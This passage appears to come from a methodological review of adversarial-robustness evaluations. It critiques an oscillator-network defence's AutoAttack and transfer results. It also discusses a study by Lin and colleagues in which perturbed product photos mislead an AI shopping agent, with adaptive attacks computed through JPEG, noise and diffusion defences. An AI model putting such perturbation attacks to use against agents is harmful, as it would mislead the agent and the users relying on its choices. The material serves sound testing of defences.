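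A transfer attack, using perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, did better than either and reduced accuracy to 70.6%. A white-box attacker could have submitted the same perturbations, so the white-box attacks were too weak and the defence's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result. They also cite the weak performance of Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.8%, as the pattern to expect when gradients are informative, but the transfer result shows the opposite pattern.

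They compare their 76.6% with DiffPure's 71.3% under the same AutoAttack mode. Lee and Kim's longer attack left DiffPure at 46.8%, so a lead under this mode may not hold under a better test.

Noise may not be the main obstacle to gradient attacks on the oscillator network. A version with non-random initial states, trained with slightly different settings, scored 76.8%. A tester could attack that version with long PGD runs and all four parts of AutoAttack, without averaging over random draws. If it also proved vulnerable to transferred perturbations, the likely obstacle would be the gradients through the oscillators or the choice of loss.

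The reported margin of 0.76 percentage points is the standard deviation over five trained networks, so it does not measure how well the attack worked. It may also understate the variation in training, because in a separate table of trial runs, two networks with the same listed settings scored 75.9% and 30.1%. Either training sometimes produces a much less robust network, or the runs differed in a setting the table leaves out.

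### When the attacker learns about the defence

Lin and colleagues tested defences for an AI agent that reads a rendered shopping page and chooses one of five products. The attacker changed each pixel value in the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. One attack ignored the defence, and the other computed gradients through it for 60 steps, averaging them over two random draws per step when the defence was randomised. The table gives the agent's accuracy on 60 pages.

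| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Divide-and-Conquer diffusion | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

(Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the parts of the page that a model attends to most.)

The fall for Gaussian noise from 39.6% to 12.1% does not isolate the effect of averaging two draws, because the two attackers also differ in what they know. Accuracy fell slightly more for JPEG compression, which involves no randomness. Lin and colleagues tested the number of draws separately, at the end of a longer attack. Using eight draws per step instead of two made no difference to accuracy for the fixed noise level, but lowered it by 2.5 percentage points for Divide-and-Conquer. Rescoring the three diffusion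 defences on 32 fresh draws changed the results by at most 2.6 points.

Adding steps to the attack reduced accuracy more than adding draws. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell by a further 15 points for the fixed noise level (95% interval 2.5 to 30) and by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer. They rightly describe the accuracies against informed attackers as upper bounds. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around Divide-and-Conquer's 57.5% accuracy runs from 45% to 70%.

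Lin and colleagues also checked that accuracy did not rise with the perturbation budget, since a larger budget can only help a competent attacker. For Divide-and-Conquer, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% between 16/255 and 24/255, but the check used only ten pages, so this is a change of half a page. At 128/255 it fell to 30%. The version with more noise had the highest accuracy against an informed attacker, at 80.8%, but they reported neither the longer attack nor the budget check for it.
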